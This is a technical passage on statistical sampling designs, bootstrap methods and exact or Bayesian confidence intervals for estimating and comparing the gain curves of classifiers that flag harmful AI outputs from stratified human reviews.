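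Most of the improvement comes from the size of the low stratum. Applying Neyman's rule to prevalence would give 65, 257 and 678 reviews and a standard error of 0.12, which is only slightly worse. The multipliers move still more reviews to the low stratum because a missed harmful output changes G(0.10) about three times as much as a detected one.

### The case for reviewing high scores

Teams that review mostly high-scored outputs usually also want to stop harmful outputs, collect examples for training and learn how many alerts are false. Reviewers found 216 harmful outputs with the original split, but would find about 21 with the best split for G(0.10). That split would also raise the standard error of the precision at depth 0.01 from 0.02 to 0.10, because the high stratum would get 26 reviews instead of 400.

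A split that is best at one depth isn't best at another. This table compares five ways to divide 1,000 reviews:

| Reviews in the high, middle and low strata | Standard error of G(0.01) | Standard error of G(0.10) | Standard error of precision at depth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 300, 300 (original) | 0.103 | 0.183 | 0.02 |
| 26, 104, 870 (best for G(0.10)) | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.10 |
| 95, 248, 657 (best for G(0.01)) | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
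| 57, 161, 782 (compromise) | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.06 |
| 10, 90, 900 (proportional to stratum size) | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.16 |

The compromise minimises the sum of the two gains' variances. To find it, the team adds σ_j² at the two depths and uses the square root of the sum in Neyman's rule. Both standard errors are then within 5% of the lowest possible. A team that cares more about one depth can give its variance more weight in the sum, and can add a term for precision in the same way.

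Other work finds that a design suited to one target can be poor for another. According to *Two-phase stratified sampling and analysis for predicting binary outcomes*, the usual advice on two-phase studies is meant for measuring associations and may be harmful when researchers want to develop and evaluate a tool that predicts risk.

To apply Neyman's rule, the team must already know the harm rates it is sampling to estimate. In the example, rough guesses are good enough. If the team expected 30 harmful outputs in the low stratum instead of the true 300, it would put about 955 reviews there. If it expected 3,000, it would put about 675 there. The standard error of G(0.10) would be 0.12 in both cases. Only a guess of zero fails, because G(0.10) would then be 1, every product in the calculation would be zero, and the rule would give no answer. A team can also update its guesses as verdicts arrive,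 as the algorithm in *TS-Neyman* (2026) does.

A simpler option is to sample every stratum at the same rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this as a starting point, because unequal rates can increase the error when human verdicts vary more than confident scores suggest. In the example, equal rates raise the variance only 3% above the minimum for G(0.10), but roughly double it for G(0.01).

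Reported savings from unequal rates vary just as much. Gilbert, Yu and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Optimal auxiliary‐covariate‐based two‐phase sampling design*, designed a sample for an HIV vaccine trial and found efficiency gains of 0% to 24% over simple random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports needing up to 12.9% fewer human reviews than with a uniform rate. That figure comes from a design with two strata, in which a language model's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other. Neither paper estimates recall, so their percentages may not apply to a gain curve.

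### Better strata

The choice of strata can matter more than the division of reviews among them. Kumar and Raj explain why in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, using the extreme case of a classifier that is always right in one group of items and always wrong in another. One label from each group is then enough to compute its accuracy. With real classifiers, they stratified items by score and in several cases cut the variance of estimated accuracy by more than 65% compared with simple random sampling. For a gain curve, each stratum would ideally contain only harmful items or only harmless ones.

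A second model can bring the low stratum closer to this ideal. The earlier model that picks out 900 low-scored outputs, including 225 of the 300 harmful ones, reduced that stratum's variance by only about 19% when used as a source of predictions. If the team instead makes those 900 outputs a stratum of their own and applies Neyman's rule to the four strata, it reviews 42 outputs from the high stratum, 165 from the middle, 104 from the 900 and 689 from the remaining 89,100. The standard error of G(0.10) then falls from 0.11 to 0.07, a 61% cut in variance.

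The second model helps more here because it changes which outputs people review. They now review about one in nine of the 900 suspicious outputs, instead of one in 103, and only 75 harmful outputs remain in the stratum with the largest weights. When a team is comparing two classifiers, B's score can serve as this second model, so the team doesn't need another one.

Better predictions can also change the best allocation. Chen and Lumley show that when the estimator uses predictions to adjust the weights, the best allocation applies Neyman's rule to the prediction errors. In their studies, however, the best design for plain weighting was typically close to the best design for adjusted weights.

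### Where two classifiers disagree

At a given depth, A and B flag the same number of items, and many of these are the same items. A harmful item that both flag adds equally to both gains, so it cancels from the difference. Let H_A be the number of harmful items that only A flags and H_B the number that only B flags. Then

$$G_A(r)-G_B(r)=\frac{H_A-H_B}{Y}$$

where Y is again the number of harmful items in the pool. The items that one classifier flags and the other doesn't are called discordant.

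Suppose that at depth 0.01 both classifiers flag the same 700 outputs, A alone flags 300 and B alone flags another 300. The team reviews all 600 discordant outputs and finds 90 harmful ones on A's side and 120 on B's. If Y is 1,250, the difference in gain (A minus B) is −30/1,250 = −0.024. Because Y is positive, uncertainty about it affects only the size of this difference, and B finds more harm in this pool whatever Y is. The difference in precision is −30/1,000 = −0.03, with no sampling error, because each classifier flags exactly 1,000 outputs.

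Neyman's rule leads to the same design. Write Δ for the difference in gains and d_i for an item's side, which is 1 if only A flags it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The linearised variable is now

$$u_i=\frac{y_i\,(d_i-\Delta)}{Y}$$

With Δ = −0.024, a harmful discordant output affects the estimate about 40 times as much as any other harmful output. If we assume for simplicity that the 300 outputs that only B flags all lie in A's middle stratum, the rule assigns 308 of 1,000 reviews to A's side and 314 to B's. Each side has only 300 outputs, so the team reviews all 600 and uses the other 400 reviews to estimate Y. Of these, about 19 go to the shared outputs, 92 to the rest of the middle stratum and 289 to the low stratum.

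This design gives the difference a standard error of about 0.007. The original sample of 400, 300 and 300 would give 0.047, twice the size of the difference. Y remains uncertain, but this has little effect on the comparison. For any Y from 550 to 1,950, the difference would stay between −0.055 and −0.015. A's gain, G(0.01), is far less certain under the new design, with a standard error of about 0.12.

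B's lead is certain only for the pool target, and only if the verdicts are correct. For the traffic target, a lead of 30 has a standard error of about √210, or 14.5, so the lead is only about two standard errors from zero.

The lead also becomes uncertain when there are too many discordant outputs to review them all. Suppose each side has 3,000 discordant outputs at depth 0.10, of which 60 are harmful on A's side and 90 on B's. If the team reviews 400 from each side, its estimate of B's lead will average 30 with a standard error of 31.

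### Designs for comparing classifiers

Xu, Hui and Grannis (2014), in *Optimal two-phase sampling design for comparing accuracies of two binary classification rules*, studied rules that either flag an item or don't, such as a classifier at a fixed depth. They derived variance formulas for the differences in recall, specificity (the share of harmless items that a rule leaves unflagged) and precision between two rules, then found the sampling design that minimises each variance. The best designs for recall and specificity were similar. Both sampled heavily from the items on which the two rules disagreed and lightly from the rest, and both reduced the variance substantially compared with simple random sampling and with proportional allocation.

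At equal depth, this similarity arises because each extra harmful item that B flags replaces a harmless one. The differences in recall and specificity therefore have the same numerator, H_A − H_B, and only their denominators differ.

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the best design depends on the prevalence and on each rule's recall and specificity. Because a team doesn't know these values in advance, Xu and colleagues recommend a heuristic. They also applied the optimal design to two algorithms for record linkage, the task of finding records that belong to the same person.

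Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, asked which sampling probabilities give a statistical test the best chance of detecting that one model has a lower average loss than another. For large samples, they proved that the chance of drawing an item should be proportional to the square root of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_1-\ell_2-\Delta_\ell)^2\big]$$

where ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 are the two models' losses on that item and Δ_ℓ is the true difference in average loss. This is Neyman's rule with every item in its own stratum, except that the mean squared deviation is taken around Δ_ℓ instead of the item's own mean.

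If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, two classifiers that agree on an item have the same loss on it, so the design rarely draws that item. If the team also has no idea which classifier is right when they disagree, the best design is a uniform random sample of the disagreements. In the example, the classifiers disagree on only 600 of 100,000 outputs at depth 0.01, so a simple random sample of the pool would need about 167 reviews to find each disagreement.

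The result concerns error rates, but at equal depth the classifier with the lower error rate also has the higher gain. If B flags 30 more harmful outputs than A, it misses 30 fewer and raises 30 fewer false alarms, so it makes 60 fewer errors. But a sample of disagreements alone can't give the size of the difference in gains, because Y includes harmful items that both classifiers flag or both miss.

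Sawade and colleagues tested their method on spam filtering, object recognition and two number-prediction tasks, with 4,109 to 169,612 items. They repeated each evaluation 5,000 times. The method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than uniform sampling to pick the better of two models just as accurately. Simplified versions, such as sampling uniformly from the items on which the models disagreed, did almost as well. In the number-prediction tasks, they also randomly swapped the two models' predictions so that neither was truly better, and the test didn't raise more false alarms than it should.

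To compare several models, they averaged the best sampling probabilities for each pair. This method, which they call a heuristic, saved 60% to 85% of the labels in the number-prediction tasks and about 70% in object recognition.

### Stratifying on both rankings

A team that wants to compare A and B at several depths can stratify on both scores. Cutoffs at depths 0.01 and 0.10 divide each classifier's scores into high, middle and low bands, which gives nine cells. The classifiers disagree at depth 0.01 on outputs in the high band of exactly one classifier, and at depth 0.10 on outputs in the low band of exactly one. The team can then set a separate sampling rate for each cell.

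In *Design and Analysis of Two-Phase Studies with Binary Outcome*, Breslow and Chatterjee (1999) similarly found that stratifying jointly by outcome and patient characteristics was more efficient than stratifying by either alone in a study of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. They chose sampling rates that gave each stratum roughly the same number of patients.

Reviewing equal numbers from each cell would be a poor choice for estimating Y in the example. If the classifiers share 7,000 of their top 10,000 outputs, the cell where both scores are low contains 87,000 outputs. An equal split among the nine cells would give it only 111 reviews, far fewer than the low stratum got even under the original split. It is better to sum σ_j² over every gain and difference that matters, as in the compromise between two depths, and then apply Neyman's rule to the cells.

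### A separate probability for each item

A team can give each item its own inclusion probability instead of forming strata. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) derives the best probabilities for any measure that is a ratio of two sums, which includes recall. For a gain, the probability should be proportional to √m_i |I_i − G|, where m_i is the predicted probability that item i is harmful and I_i is 1 if the classifier flags it. If this gives an item a probability above 1, the team reviews it for certain and divides the remaining budget among the others.

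They compare two ways to draw the sample. Importance sampling makes a fixed number of draws with replacement, with some items more likely to be drawn than others. Poisson sampling decides at random whether to include each item, independently of the others and with a probability set for that item. Of the two, only Poisson sampling can guarantee that an item is included. In the comparison at depth 0.01, the best importance sample of 1,000 draws would miss about a third of the 600 discordant outputs because many draws would repeat earlier ones, so B's lead would no longer be certain.

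Yilmaz and colleagues prove that for large pools the expected squared error of Poisson sampling is no higher than that of importance sampling. When the sample is a small fraction of the pool, the ratio of the first error to the second is at most about 1 minus that fraction, so reviewing 1,000 items from a pool of 100,000 guarantees an improvement of only 1%. The advantage grows as reviewers see more of the pool or as more items get a probability of 1.

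Their experiments agree with the theory. One used 11,200 images of handwritten digits and a classifier that detected the digit 8. Over 3,000 repetitions, the two methods had similar errors when few images were labelled, and Poisson sampling did clearly better as the labelled share grew. On a set of 600 online comments with six kinds of toxicity, Poisson sampling did better even when few comments were labelled. The best design for estimating a measure was the one derived for that measure.

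The number of reviews varies under Poisson sampling, so a plan for 1,000 reviews would typically be off by about 30. Fixed-size draws within strata avoid this problem, so Poisson sampling is most useful for live traffic or when items need individual selection probabilities.

Individual review probabilities also make it easier to trust a prediction too much. If reviewers see one in 103 outputs with a predicted harm rate of one in 300, an output with a predicted rate of one in three million might have a 100 times smaller chance of review, about one in 10,300. If that output were harmful and the sample included it, it would add 10,300 to an estimated total of harmful outputs that should be 1,250.

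The remedy is to set a minimum inclusion probability. For example, the team can allocate 90% of its reviews according to the best design and spread the other 10% evenly over the pool. With 1,000 reviews, every output then has at least a one in 1,000 chance of review, and no weight exceeds 1,000. If the predictions were right, setting this minimum would raise the standard error by only about 5%.

Yilmaz and colleagues guard against overconfidence differently. They replace each prediction with 0.9 times its value plus 0.05, so no item's predicted chance of being harmful falls below 5%. This worked well in their experiments, but it would be too strong for the low stratum in the example. Predicted rates of one in 300 and one in three million would both become about 5%, and the design would lose most of the information in the predictions.

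A long agent session also takes longer to review than a short reply. *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (Sawade, 2013) extends the sampling probabilities to items that take different amounts of effort to label. With strata, the best number of reviews in stratum j is proportional to N_jσ_j/√c_j, where c_j is the time one review takes. Other things being equal, a team should sample sessions that take four times as long to review at half the rate. Sawade also found that choosing items in this way helped especially when one class was rare, as harm usually is.

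### Reusing an old sample

A team may later want to evaluate classifier C, which didn't exist when the team drew the sample. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had this problem, because they often judge only the documents that the participating systems rank highest, a practice called pooling. A new system that finds relevant documents outside this set can get too low a score.

Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016) avoid this bias in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* by drawing documents at random and storing each one's sampling probability with its judgment. The sample then gives unbiased estimates for a new system, as long as every relevant document had some chance of being selected. Their designs for comparing systems generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods. A gain estimated this way has only the small bias that is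 usual when estimating a ratio.

Pooling doesn't always cause serious errors. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) examined 58 search systems that had not contributed to a well-known set of judgments and found no strong bias against them. But that set has a reputation for high quality, and a safety team can't assume its old alerts are as good, especially if C detects a kind of attack that A misses.

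An old sample may give an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of C's gain. Suppose C's top 1,000 outputs include 200 from A's low stratum, where the original design reviewed one in 300. The sample has about a 51% chance of including none of the 200. If it includes a harmful one, C's estimated gain rises by about 0.24. The team can fix this by reviewing all 200, which gives each a weight of 1, and keeping the old weights for everything else.

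If developers used the old sample's verdicts to train C, the sample is no longer valid for evaluating C. C would then tend to rank the reviewed outputs more accurately than the rest of the pool, and the weights can't correct for that. The team needs to keep those verdicts out of C's training data or draw a new sample.

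## Sampling theory on resampling intervals

The standard errors so far came from a formula. The bootstrap estimates them from repeated draws instead. In a two-phase sample, chance affects both which outputs enter the pool and which of them reviewers see, so the draws have to imitate both steps.

Saegusa and Wellner prove that in large samples the errors from these two sources add up. Let f be any quantity that can be measured on an item, Pf its average over the traffic and P̂f its weighted average in the reviewed sample. Then

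$$\sqrt{N}\,(\hat P f-Pf)\;\approx\;\mathbb{G}f+\sum_j\sqrt{\nu_j}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}}\;\mathbb{G}_jf$$

where ν_j is the share of traffic that falls in stratum j and p_j is the share of the stratum that reviewers see. The term 𝔾f is the phase-one error. It has a normal distribution with the variance of f across all traffic. Each 𝔾_jf is the error from choosing which items to review in stratum j, and it has the variance of f within that stratum. All of these terms are independent.

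A lower sampling rate p makes the estimate less precise by increasing the factor √((1 − p)/p). In the example, this factor is 1.2 for the high stratum, 5.4 for the middle one and 17.3 for the low one.

For a gain, f is the linearised variable u, and the theorem gives the same variance as the earlier formula for the traffic target. Phase one alone would give G(0.10) a standard error of about 0.012, and phase two gives 0.18. The theorem holds for all cut-offs at once, so it can also be used to build simultaneous bands around the whole curve.

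### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Efron's original bootstrap would draw 1,000 verdicts with replacement from the team's 1,000 verdicts. *A unified principled framework for resampling based on pseudo-populations* (2017) explains that this doesn't work for survey samples, because the sampling design makes the selected items depend on one another.

Resampling without the weights produces an interval for the wrong estimate. In about 95% of resamples, G(0.10) then falls between 0.986 and 1 instead of around 0.76.

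Even with the weights restored, resampling all 1,000 verdicts together ignores the strata. The design fixed the number of reviews in the high stratum at 400, but a resample would typically miss that number by about 15. The standard error of the estimated number of harmful outputs in the high stratum is then 32, when it should be 19. Resampling each stratum separately lowers it to 25. The remaining excess comes from drawing with replacement. Reviewers saw 40% of this stratum with no repeats, and such a sample can't stray as far from the stratum's true harm rate as one with repeats.

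Small strata cause an error in the other direction, because resampling n items from n gives a variance that is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The effect is negligible in a stratum with 300 reviews, but it halves the variance in a stratum with two. A team that divides its pool into many strata can easily end up with a few that small.

None of this changes the low stratum much. With the weights applied, every version gives a standard error of about 300 for the stratum's harmful count, so the standard error of G(0.10) is roughly right. The errors matter most where reviewers see a large share of the items. In the comparison of A and B at depth 0.01, the team reviewed all 600 discordant outputs and found that B led by 30. Resampling each side with replacement would give that lead a standard error of 11.6. The correct standard error is 0 if the target is the pool and about 14.5 if the target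 is the traffic.

### Three bootstraps that follow the design

Chauvet (2025), in *A review of bootstrap methods for survey sampling*, describes the main replacements. J. N. K. Rao and C. F. J. Wu published one of them, the rescaled bootstrap, in 1988. For a stratified review sample, it works as follows:

1. In each stratum, draw n_j − 1 of the n_j reviewed items at random with replacement. Let m_i be the number of times item i comes up.
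2. Multiply the item's sampling weight by

$$a_i=1-\lambda_j+\lambda_j\,\frac{n_j}{n_j-1}\,m_i,\qquad \lambda_j=\sqrt{1-\frac{n_j}{N_j}}$$

3. Recalculate the gain with the new weights.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say, 2,000 times.

Drawing n_j − 1 items and scaling up by n_j/(n_j − 1) removes the error in small strata. The factor λ_j accounts for sampling without replacement. It is 0.77 in the high stratum, so an output that isn't drawn keeps 23% of its weight, one drawn once keeps all of it, and one drawn twice gets 178%. In a stratum that reviewers have seen in full, λ_j is zero and the weights never change. The common form that Chauvet describes sets λ_j to 1, which overstates the variance when reviewers see a large share of a stratum.

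The pseudo-population bootstrap, which Chauvet traces to a 1980 paper by Gross, builds an artificial pool and samples from it:

1. Copy each reviewed item as many times as its sampling weight.
2. From the copies in each stratum, draw n_j at random without replacement.
3. Recalculate the gain with the original weights, and repeat from step 2.

In the low stratum, each of the 300 reviewed outputs becomes 300 copies. The artificial stratum therefore has 90,000 outputs, including 300 copies of the one harmful output that reviewers found. In the high stratum, the weight is 2.5, which is not a whole number. Saegusa uses a rule that rounds such weights down or up at random. Here the rule makes two copies of every output in 40% of resamples and three in the other 60%, which gives the right variance on average.

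Both methods serve the pool target, because they repeat only the choice of items to review. For the traffic target, Saegusa multiplies two sets of random weights:

1. Run the pseudo-population bootstrap, and let W_i⁽²⁾ be the number of copies of item i that it draws.
2. Draw for each item an independent positive number W_i⁽¹⁾ with mean 1 and variance p_j/(2 − p_j). A gamma distribution will do.
3. Multiply the item's sampling weight by both numbers, recalculate the gain and repeat.

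The phase-one variance is 0.25 in the high stratum and 0.0017 in the low one. All the outputs arrived in the same way, but the variances differ because a reviewed output in the low stratum stands for 300 others, and most of their separate variation averages out. If the team gave each reviewed output a phase-one weight with a variance of 1, as in an ordinary bootstrap, the low stratum's variance would be about three times too large.

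Saegusa proves that this bootstrap reproduces the limit above, including the contributions of both phases, for any quantity whose average over the traffic is zero. Other quantities need a further centring step. The linearised gain does not need that step, because u sums to zero.

Saegusa also tried the method on simulated survival data with 400 and 800 patients, where it closely matched the standard variance estimates. The phase-two sample included every patient who had the event and 30% of the others. This problem is much easier than finding rare harm, because no rare case could fall in a thinly sampled stratum.

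Some designs need a different bootstrap. If live traffic is sampled by sending each item to review independently with probability p_i, each weight can be multiplied by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance 1 − p_i. Chauvet warns that the pseudo-population method can fail for systematic sampling, such as sorting outputs by score and reviewing every 300th. *A unified principled framework for resampling based on pseudo-populations* also warns that an earlier rescaling method fails when the measured variable is related to the variables that set the sampling rates. A safety team's sampling rates depend on the score, which the team hopes is strongly related to harm, so a method with this flaw would be a poor choice.

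### What to recalculate in each resample

For the pool target, an output should keep the flag it got in the full pool. If a program instead ranked the 1,000 resampled outputs and took the top 100, all 100 would come from the high stratum, which supplied 400 of the 1,000. The program would then report an estimate of the gain at a depth of about 0.0025 as G(0.10).

For the traffic target, however, the cut-off varies from week to week with the scores. This variation cancels part of the phase-one error. In a week with unusually many high-scored harmful outputs, the cut-off for the top 1% rises, and some of those outputs fall below it. If a fifth of the outputs near that cut-off are harmful, the phase-one standard error of G(0.01) is 0.012 with a moving cut-off, compared with 0.014 with a fixed one.

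Recalculating the cut-off with Saegusa's phase-one weights can't reproduce this movement, because the weights vary too little in the low stratum. In the example, phase two contributes 0.10, so the team can keep the cut-off fixed and accept a slightly wide interval. With many more reviews, calculating the movement by formula would be worthwhile.

The team must re-estimate anything it estimated from the verdicts in every resample. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) follows this rule in a study of surveys with missing answers. It draws 1,000 units from 20,000, copies each one 20 times and takes 250 resamples. In every resample, it rebuilds the groups it uses to correct for missing answers. A team that tunes how much to rely on a model's predictions should likewise repeat the tuning in every resample. The review strata are an exception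 because the team fixed them before seeing any verdicts.

When the sample's weights are calibrated, each resample's weights can be adjusted to match either the average prediction over the whole pool or the average prediction in the original weighted sample. Saegusa shows that both choices give the right variance, but the second centres the resamples on the uncalibrated estimate. With the second choice, the standard error is correct, but an interval read directly from the resampled gains is in the wrong place.

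### Scoring both classifiers on the same resample

To get an interval for the difference between A and B, the team should calculate both gains from the same resample and record the difference. Suppose that at depth 0.01 the original sample gives weighted counts of 500 harmful outputs for A and 530 for B, out of 1,250. The gains are then 0.400 and 0.424.

Both gains depend on the one harmful output from the low stratum, which neither classifier flags at this depth. When a resample omits it, the total falls to 950, and the gains rise to 0.53 for A and 0.56 for B. When a resample includes it twice, the total is 1,550, and the gains fall to 0.32 for A and 0.34 for B. B stays ahead by 0.02 or 0.03 in both cases. If A's gain came from a resample without that output and B's from one that included it twice, A would seem to lead by 0.18.

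The difference in gain has a standard error of about 0.047 with shared resamples, but it would be about 0.15 with separate ones. Separate resampling treats an error common to both classifiers as two unrelated errors. Checking whether the two classifiers' separate intervals overlap has the same flaw.

### Turning resamples into an interval

The percentile interval, the simplest choice, is the middle 95% of the resampled gains. The reverse percentile interval uses the resampled errors instead. If resampled gains fall as much as 0.28 below the estimate, the estimate may be 0.28 below the truth, so the upper limit is the estimate plus 0.28. Chauvet considers the reverse percentile interval more in line with the logic of the bootstrap. A studentised interval divides each resampled error by that resample's own standard error, which in large samples corrects for skewness that a normal interval ignores.

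These methods agree when the resampled gains have a narrow, symmetric distribution. For G(0.10) in the example, they don't:

| Interval | Limits for G(0.10) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.40 to 1.12 |
| Normal on the logit scale | 0.31 to 0.96 |
| Percentile | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Reverse percentile | 0.52 to 1.04 |
| Studentised | no lower limit |

The one harmful output in the low stratum causes the problem. The resampled gains form separate clusters near 1, 0.76, 0.61 and so on, depending on how many times a resample includes that output. The studentised interval fails because the formula gives a standard error of zero whenever a resample omits the output, so the error divided by its standard error is infinite in more than a third of resamples.

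A logit transformation keeps normal limits between 0 and 1, but it doesn't work for every method. The reverse percentile interval on that scale runs from 0 to about 0.92, because a resampled gain of 1 has an infinite logit. The percentile interval is the same on either scale, because the transformation doesn't change the order of the resampled gains. It also stays between 0 and 1, so it is the safest of the resampling intervals here, as long as reviewers have found some harm below the cut-off.

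Published evaluations also contain impossible limits. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the recall of searches for documents relevant to lawsuits. The organisers of a 2009 competition had used normal intervals. After Webber corrected an error in their variance formula, one team's estimated recall of 0.78 still had an interval from 0.49 to 1.07. Reviewers had already found relevant documents that the team had missed, so its recall had to be below 1.

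### When reviewers find no harm below the cut-off

In about 37% of samples from the example pool, reviewers find no harm in the low stratum, so the pseudo-population has none there either. Every resample then gives G(0.10) = 1, and all 2,000 repetitions produce an interval from 1 to 1. The rescaled bootstrap and Saegusa's bootstrap do the same, since neither can put harm into a stratum where the sample has none. More resamples don't help, and neither does a nested bootstrap, which resamples each resample to check an interval's coverage.

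In the example pool, a bootstrap interval for G(0.10) with a stated coverage of 95% contains the true gain in at most 63% of samples. This is consistent with the theory, which applies only to large samples.

An interval from 1 to 1 looks suspicious, but at depth 0.01 the same sample gives a misleading interval that looks plausible. The estimated gain is 500/950, or 0.53, and the percentile interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.67. This interval excludes the true gain of 0.40 because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the low stratum.

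Webber points out that a developer who evaluates their own search and reports only the estimate has a bad incentive to use a smaller sample, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document. A company that evaluates its own safety classifier has the same incentive. With 100 reviews in the low stratum instead of 300, the chance of an apparently perfect G(0.10) would rise from 37% to 72%.

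### Exact bounds for each stratum

The exact bound that Tang and colleagues use when reviewers find no harm also works when they find some. If a stratum holds R harmful outputs among N_j, the number X that reviewers find in a random sample of n_j follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(X=x)=\binom{R}{x}\binom{N_j-R}{n_j-x}\bigg/\binom{N_j}{n_j}$$

With no harmful outputs among 300 from the low stratum, the one-sided 95% upper bound on R is about 890. If the team treats the count of 950 harmful outputs above the cut-off as exact, G(0.10) could be as low as 950/(950 + 890), or 0.52. The earlier bound of 1,100 is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

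The 950 is itself an estimate, so a full interval has to combine bounds from all three strata. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) solves a similar problem for experiments. It finds an exact interval for each of two hypergeometric counts, splitting the total allowed error equally between them (a Bonferroni adjustment), and then combines the intervals' endpoints.

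With three strata, each stratum's interval gets a third of the allowed error. To compute the lower limit of G(0.10), the team combines the lowest plausible harmful counts in the high and middle strata, about 453 and 225, with the highest plausible count in the low stratum. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in the low stratum, its highest plausible count is about 1,420, and the interval for G(0.10) runs from 0.32 to 1. If they find one, that count rises to about 2,030, and the lower limit falls to 0.25.

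Such intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, but they are wider than they need to be. One reason is that they add up the worst cases for each stratum, which are unlikely to occur together. Another is that exact intervals for a single count are themselves too wide. Webber shows that for a sample of 20, the standard exact interval for a proportion has an average coverage of 97.7% instead of 95%. In *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) reduce this excess for a single stratum by using exact intervals with the smallest possible average size. Their method doesn't remove the extra width that comes from combining strata.

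### Bayesian draws

Webber's preferred method also works stratum by stratum, but it draws plausible harmful counts at random instead of combining extremes. Suppose reviewers found x_j harmful items among n_j:

1. In each stratum, draw a harm rate from a beta distribution with parameters x_j + 0.5 and n_j − x_j + 0.5.
2. Draw the number of harmful items among the N_j − n_j unreviewed ones, using that rate, and add x_j.
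3. Calculate the gain from the strata's harmful counts.
4. Repeat 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. If reviewers found no harm below the cut-off, set the upper limit to 1.

The first two steps amount to a draw from a beta-binomial distribution. The added 0.5s are the prior, the assumption about the harm rate before anyone sees a verdict. They let a draw include harm in a stratum where reviewers found none, which a bootstrap of the verdicts cannot do. If the cut-off lies inside a stratum, the team splits the stratum there and treats the two parts separately.

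For G(0.10), the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.97 when reviewers find one harmful output in the low stratum, and from about 0.56 to 1 when they find none. In the example pool, the interval would contain the true gain in about 98% of samples. These intervals apply to the pool target because the draws fill in only the verdicts the team doesn't have.

Webber compared nine intervals in simulations. One set of simulations imitated large legal searches, with 0.3% to 11.5% of documents relevant and typically only 0.5% of the unretrieved documents reviewed. The normal interval had a mean coverage of 86%. Adding two relevant and two irrelevant documents to each sample, a well-known correction for simple proportions, lowered this to 83%. The beta-binomial interval had a mean coverage of 95%, but it was wider on average, at 0.28 compared with 0.23 for the normal interval.

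The 95% coverage is an average over many simulated collections, so coverage can be lower in a particular one. Webber therefore recommends an exact method for anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum. In a sizeable minority of the simulated collections, the normal interval's coverage was closer to 95% than the beta-binomial's, but in others it failed badly. An evaluator can't tell from the sample which kind of collection they have.

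The prior has more influence when there are many small strata. Suppose the team had divided the low stratum into nine bands of 10,000 outputs, reviewed about 33 in each and found one harmful output in total. The 0.5s would add an average of about 150 harmful outputs to each band. The draws for the whole stratum would average about 1,600, compared with 450 if the team had not divided it.

### Merging strata and reviewing more

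Merging thinly reviewed strata before calculating an interval avoids this problem and also tightens exact bounds. Suppose the low stratum consisted of three bands of 30,000 items, with 100 reviews in each and no harm found. The separate 95% upper bounds would be about 880 harmful items per band, which add up to roughly 2,650. If the bands were treated as one stratum, the same 300 verdicts would give a bound of 890. The merged bound is valid because, for any given total, finding no harm is most likely when the harm is spread evenly over the bands.

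This argument requires the same sampling rate in every band. The bands should also lie on the same side of the cut-off. Merging the low stratum with the middle one would mix harm that A flags at depth 0.10 with harm that it misses, which is the distinction the team wants to measure.

If the whole region below the cut-off is already one stratum, the only remaining way to narrow the interval without stronger assumptions is to review more of it. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), which is about people checking whether two records belong to the same person, gives a formula for the number of reviews:

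$$n_j=\frac{z^2q(1-q)N_j}{z^2q(1-q)+h^2(N_j-1)}$$

Here q is a guess at the rate in the stratum, h is the margin of error the team will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a harm rate of one in 300 to within one in 300, reviewers would have to review about 1,130 low-scored outputs. The paper suggests keeping q away from 0 and 1 to keep the calculation stable, with 0.05 as an example minimum. With that minimum the formula would give about 13,900 reviews, so a team looking for rare harm should use its best guess for q instead.

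The formula assumes a roughly normal distribution, which is doubtful when reviewers expect to find about four harmful outputs. A team that wants to show that A misses very little can plan from the exact bound instead. Taking the 950 harmful outputs above the cut-off as given, the team would need to review about 2,500 outputs from the low stratum and find none harmful to conclude with 95% confidence that G(0.10) is at least 0.90. If the stratum held 300 harmful outputs, the chance of finding none in that sample would be about one in 5,000.

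## Simulations in which every item is labelled

Even if reviewers saw every output in the pool, an estimate of the traffic target would still have error because the pool contains only the outputs that happened to arrive. Researchers have studied this error in drug screening, where the gain curve is called the hit enrichment curve and some benchmark collections have a laboratory result for every compound.

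Ash and Hughes-Oliver point out two correlations that a simple interval ignores. Within each classifier, whether it flags one item depends on the other items' scores, because its cut-off depends on all the scores in the data. Results are also correlated between classifiers, because they score the same items and tend to flag the same harmful ones.

### A cut-off that moves with the data

In the pool of 100,000 outputs, a cut-off that moves with the data lowered the phase-one standard error of G(0.01) from 0.014 to 0.012. Jiang and Zhao (2014), in *Some technical details on confidence intervals for LIFT measures in data mining*, derive the large-sample variance behind this reduction:

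$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{G(1-G)}{N\pi}\left[1-2\Lambda+\frac{\Lambda^2\,r(1-r)}{\pi\,G(1-G)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of items, π is the share that are harmful, G is the gain at depth r, and Λ is the harm rate among items that score exactly at the cut-off. The fraction in front is the binomial variance, which treats each harmful item as an independent coin toss. The bracket corrects this variance for the moving cut-off, and is 0.73 for A at depth 0.01, where Λ is 0.2.

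The linearised variable shows where the correction comes from. With a fixed cut-off it was y_i(I_i − G)/Y, and with a moving one it becomes

$$u_i=\frac{(y_i-\Lambda)(I_i-G)}{Y}$$

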